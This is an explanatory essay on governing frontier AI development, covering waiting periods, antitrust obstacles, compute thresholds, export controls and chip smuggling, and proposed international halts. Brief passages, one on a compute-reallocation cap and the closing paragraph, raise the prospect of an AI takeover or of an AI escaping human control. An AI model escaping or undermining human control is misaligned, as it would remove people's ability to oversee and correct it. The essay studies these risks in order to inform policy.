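A waiting period does more, because it keeps the newest AI out of the research. Lifland expects that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their work isn't independent confirmation. Amodei had written in September that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. If delays grew in proportion to Gould and Bostock's 60-day result, gaining one year would require a waiting period of nearly six months.

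The number of projects also matters. Suppose again that each project would finish at a random time within the same two years, and that a six-week delay sets a company back a full six weeks.

| | 3 projects | 10 projects | 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay to the first AGI if one company waits six weeks | 13 days | 3 days | Less than 2 hours |
| The same if every company waits | 42 days | 42 days | 42 days |
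| Chance that all agree, if each has a 5% chance of refusing | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |

As the field grows, a delay by one company achieves less, so an agreement matters more, but it also becomes much less likely.

Defenders reply that extra time at the frontier helps even if others follow. A dangerous ability usually appears first in the leader's model. If the leader spends six weeks finding out how to control it and publishes the method, followers can use it when they reach the same point. This argument needs only the few-at-first version of the assumption. But the length of the lead limits how long the leader can pause. If Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind, American companies that stop for longer will lose their lead. A pause of that length is shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for, and far shorter than the "many years" Lifland thinks necessary, which is why Lifland wants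 an international agreement.

Followers learn from the leaders' papers and train on answers from the leaders' models, so a slower leader gives them less to copy. This may make the limit a little looser than it looks. RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI have made such copying harder and that this has made it easier for them to consider slowing down.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

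American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products looks a lot like one. As with the assist clause, the agreements that would work best are the most likely to be illegal, because the legal problem is worst when there are few firms. If three companies make all the best models and agree to delay the next ones, customers can't go anywhere else. A court has less reason to worry if only three companies out of a hundred agree, but then the agreement does almost nothing for safety.

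Safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because it thought cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that judges may not ask whether competition itself is bad. Agreements to go slowly also have an unflattering precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. The carmakers, which had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, settled without admitting the charge.

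Pachocki's proposal seems to avoid a formal agreement. As Kaplan describes it, each laboratory would independently adopt common limits and commit not to cross them until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. This is legally safer than a contract, but if each company adopts a limit only because it expects the others to, a regulator could still infer an understanding between them. Hua and Belfield found the same problem with matching copies of the assist clause. Companies take less legal risk when they share test methods or accident reports, which don't keep any product off the market.

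Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and it gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Nobody has tried using it for an agreement to limit AI progress. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, since competitors wouldn't have to agree with each other to obey it.

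## Government strategies that needed few projects

A government that sets one limit for every AI company has to know which organisations are building advanced AI and be able to check whether they obey. This strategy relies on the controllable-set version of the few-projects assumption, which holds if there are few enough developers to check one by one, or if every developer has to buy some ingredient that officials can count. Most plans since 2018 have relied on chips as that ingredient. The strategy doesn't require one project to be ahead of the rest, or strictly require there to be few projects.

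### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang complained that most writing on AI and society mentioned computing power only to say how much it had grown. He argued that changes in how chips are designed or who supplies them would affect how people could use machine learning. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues made the full case for regulating AI through its hardware. They found computing power easier to control, in four ways, than the other things a project needs (data, algorithms and skilled people).

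Large amounts of computing are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts that year. A chip's owner can also stop other people from using it, but nobody can do that with a published algorithm. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a new method of encryption, and failed. Officials can count chips and look up their speeds, while talent has no standard unit of measurement. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build.

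A government that monitored chip suppliers would know where the chips went, but not what they were used for. Sastry and colleagues point out that a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't reveal which models it runs, so owners would have to report on their customers. They add that some owners might build data centres underground or inside another industrial site.

### How a threshold picks out developers

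Laws usually identify the developers that matter by their training compute, measured in single arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A developer that uses 30,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) therefore performs about

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 10^26 operations.

A developer knows how many operations a training run will use before starting it, so a regulator can require anyone planning a very large run to report it before there is a model to test. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, which no publicly known model had reached at the time. The order also covered any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training threshold in about 12 days.

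| Rule | Threshold, in operations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to notify the government and share safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model |
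| California's SB 53 (in force from January 2026) | 10^26, including later rounds of training | Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |

The EU's figure is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is harmless, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the list or change the figure without a new law. It may have to change the figure as more models pass it. GPT-4 was one of very few models above 10^25 when the EU agreed on that figure in December 2023, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by the middle of 2025.

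### What cheaper computing does to a fixed threshold

The cost of training a program to classify ImageNet pictures with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both contributed. Cheaper chips let more developers reach a legal threshold for training compute, but better algorithms let developers build equally capable models without reaching it.

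The table follows a hypothetical model that takes 10^26 operations and costs $100 million in year 0. The price of computing halves every two years, and the number of operations needed for the same performance falls 2.8-fold a year, the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models.

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed to match the model | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 |
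| Cost of a run at the 10^26 threshold | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |

By year 6, the law covers a company that can spend $12.5 million on one run, but not a company that builds a copy of the model that worried lawmakers in year 0, because the copy takes only a five-hundredth of the threshold. The copy would also fall below the EU's lower threshold after a little over two years.

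A regulator that lowers the threshold to keep covering such copies will have to supervise more and more developers, most of them harmless. If it raises the threshold to follow the frontier, it will have only a few developers to supervise, but it will stop covering older capabilities, even ones that could help someone design a pathogen.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, described a different problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers had started to get better answers by letting a model work longer on each question, so part of a system's ability now came from computing done after training. Training thresholds don't count this computing, and Ord thought the change could derail regulation that relied on them. He also thought it would make stolen or published models less useful, because someone who obtained a model that needed many chips to answer a hard question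 would still have to find the chips.

Ord thought the effects were harder to predict if developers used the extra computing inside the laboratory, for instance by having one model write long solutions and training the next model on them. A regulator would then have to decide whether writing the solutions counts as training.

Measuring companies instead of models would avoid both difficulties. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company disclose how it divides all its computing power and that an independent auditor check the disclosure. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research into more capable AI. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is most likely too short a delay to prevent an AI takeover. The auditor would need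 to know each company's work well enough to tell capability research from safety research, so this scheme depends more than a threshold does on having only a few companies to cover.

### Export controls

Export controls apply the same reasoning to countries. On 7 October 2022, the US government banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and tightly restricted the equipment and software for making them. Sellers need a licence to export chips that exceed set performance limits. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories, such as TSMC's, make with American technology. They left out consumer chips, such as those in gaming computers, although Sastry and colleagues note that these are becoming powerful enough to matter.

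The controls are meant to keep restricted chips out of one country for the long term, but many have got through. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and South-East Asian trade data to trace three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips: purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia, and a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Blackwell, a newer restricted chip, in Chinese models.

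The highest estimate is 1.5 million smuggled chips, from analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. If each were as good as an H100, they would be enough for 50 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, and even a tenth of them would be enough for five. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive late, so the controls may still explain part of why Chinese models trail American ones by 6 to 12 months, but that delay is much shorter than a barrier of "many years".

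The controls may also weaken other kinds of chip regulation. Sastry and colleagues report a worry that the United States imposed them too early and would have been wiser to keep China dependent on suppliers in democratic countries. If China learns to make enough advanced chips itself, American officials will no longer be able to count China's chips by monitoring TSMC, and will need China's permission to inspect its factories.

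### One national or international project

Some people would prefer a single developer. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman quote his claim that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give as great an advantage. He also thought a long lead would leave time for safety work, which a two-month lead would not. He expected any treaty to be unstable, since each side would be too tempted to break it.

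Aschenbrenner's strategy needed a single country to lead. That lead doesn't exist at present, so his case now depends on whether a government could create one.

Forethought doubts that merging the Western projects would lengthen their lead over China. The merged project would have more computing power, but it might also be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. A longer lead could in principle reduce racing, because the leader would have time to pause. But politicians who had set up the project to beat China would find it hard to stop at the crucial moment.

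It is just as uncertain whether a centralised project would improve security. Spies would have fewer systems to attack, and the government could help to defend them, but each system would be valuable enough to attract much more serious attacks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the project could also be compromised before it opens. If it used parts from existing supply chains, its data centres might contain Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices, and moving those supply chains to America would take years.

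Forethought tentatively opposes a single Western project, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power. A government could reduce that danger by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but could later reverse that policy. Forethought is much more confident that nobody should be sure centralising would be good.

Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premises and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. They warn of a pre-emptive attack by America's rivals, which America could rule out only if the rivals didn't understand the stakes (which contradicts the case for racing), if it kept the project secret (unlikely for something so large), or if the rivals expected to win (in which case America can't count on winning). They add that people would be most likely to lose control of a superintelligence if its abilities grew extremely fast, as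 the case for racing assumes.

They call the situation a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country values the outcome at 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if only the other side races. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above 50%, and inspections can raise p. But if racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever p is, and inspections won't help unless they come with penalties. Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is over whether winning alone would be better or worse than a shared halt.

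Katzke and Futerman are probably too optimistic about inspections. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, as weapons were in past cases where arms control worked. In late 2026, the most likely builders of superintelligence are companies that sell AI to the public and use the same kinds of chips for customers as for research.

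A joint international project would leave no rival. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would still have to stop everyone else from building it, so the consortium would need the same inspections as a halt to development.

### A negotiated halt or slowdown

MIRI's researchers have drafted the most detailed treaty for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that eventually includes, or restrains, every other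 country.

The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could go on using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at 40% of full speed, would take five years to perform 10^24 operations. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier.

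*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments would ideally approve each system based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. It uses training compute thresholds instead because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to make safety cases practical.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, recommend a slowdown called Plan A. In their scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. As Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and use sales records and electricity use to find existing ones. They then move the existing chips to data centres where each side can audit the other. The plan's designers estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing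 chips. Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

Plan A would increase the number of projects. AI research would become public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of the present race to have much of a lead, or to slow down voluntarily if it does. Its plan doesn't require a leading project or a small number of projects, but it would fail without control over chips.

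A government could also start by regulating its own country's companies. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with ideas for domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argue that these rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal.

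### How long a deal could last

Alexander gives three reasons why a slowdown can't last indefinitely. Treaties collapse, as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips could eventually build a dangerous AI with them, though the plan's designers think this would take more than a decade. And if chips and algorithms keep improving, a university department's hardware will one day be enough to build one, and no government could then be sure that another was complying. He expects this to happen within a few decades.

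Better algorithms would reduce the computing needed to build a forbidden AI. The table shows when each loophole would become large enough to build one, depending on how quickly that requirement falls. In this simplified case, training the AI takes 10^27 operations when MIRI's treaty begins. For Plan A, building it at first takes all of one country's chips.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | MIRI: a permitted run of 10^24 operations | MIRI: 16 unmonitored H100s running for a year | Plan A: the hidden 1.5% of chips |
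|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (recent estimate) | 7 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 1.7-fold | 13 years | 16 years | 8 years |
| 1.2-fold | 38 years | 47 years | 23 years |

At the recent pace, neither deal would last a decade without changes. The coalition could lower MIRI's thresholds as algorithms improved, but would then have to monitor much smaller groups of chips. The treaty sets the 16-chip limit in H100-equivalents, so faster chips wouldn't loosen it, but they would make a secret cluster easier to hide. If one new chip did the work of eight H100s, inspectors would be looking for two chips instead of 16.

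In the table's simple model, the hidden chips take more than a decade only if the requirement falls by less than about 1.5-fold a year. The decline could be that slow, because many of the recent gains came from methods that work best at very large scale, and Plan A includes measures to slow research on algorithms. But Plan A also makes research public, so a secret project could use every published improvement.

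One critic of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thought researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. He wanted security clearances for advanced AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they knew. Another reader asked what would happen when the American and Chinese governments both had such a method. Each could run it in secret without the other being able to check, so restricting publication would keep the method from criminals but wouldn't save their deal. A participant who preferred to restrict the supply of chips thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

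An early collapse would be more dangerous under Plan A than under a halt. Dozens of companies would be at the frontier, with large data centres and full knowledge of one another's methods, and nothing would stop them from racing.

### Preparing for many developers

Other strategies assume that dangerous capabilities will spread. In 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued against trying to prevent misuse by keeping these capabilities out of the wrong hands. She proposed that governments use "adaptation buffers", the periods between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Pilz and colleagues had recommended a similar approach in 2023, in which the largest developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and tell the government, so that it could prepare defences before others could train equally capable models.

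This strategy assumes only that few projects can build advanced AI at first, and it uses the falling cost of entry to estimate how long governments have before more groups can do so. A group with a hundredth of the original developer's budget might have to wait about four years, but this period ends as soon as anyone publishes or leaks the weights of an equally capable model. Because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best public ones, governments should usually plan on having months, not years.

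In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further, arguing that policies to keep AI in a few hands make society more fragile, because one leak can defeat the policies and many people end up relying on the same few systems. They preferred resilience, which means strengthening defences where people would do harm. For example, if software companies use AI to find and fix flaws in their own programs, the fixes protect them against attackers whatever model the attackers use. Such measures work equally well however many AI projects exist, and they are worth having even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear.

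A government can combine these approaches. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a strategy by the research organisation RAND in which the United States would keep its options open by investing in ways to monitor computing and verify agreements, in emergency plans, and in the ability of citizens and companies to respond to change.

The main reply to Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor is that some harms leave no time to adapt. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines that December, after more than a million people had died. A few months' warning that AI could help design a new pathogen would not be enough to develop a vaccine against a pathogen nobody had seen. Pilz and colleagues accept that attackers may have a large advantage in biotechnology even against defenders with better models, and say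 governments may need to restrict the spread of such capabilities early. Governments can sometimes do this without restricting AI, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to order to check their customers' orders. There are far fewer of these companies than people who can download a model.

Adapting to an AI that escapes human control is harder, because the first model able to escape would probably belong to a leading developer. In that case, there would be no buffer. Narayanan and Kapoor think a sudden loss of control is unlikely, because they expect people to decide how much power AI systems get and to extend it gradually. Scher and colleagues think it is likely enough that governments should stop the leading projects before they finish, which is possible only while governments can still find the chips.
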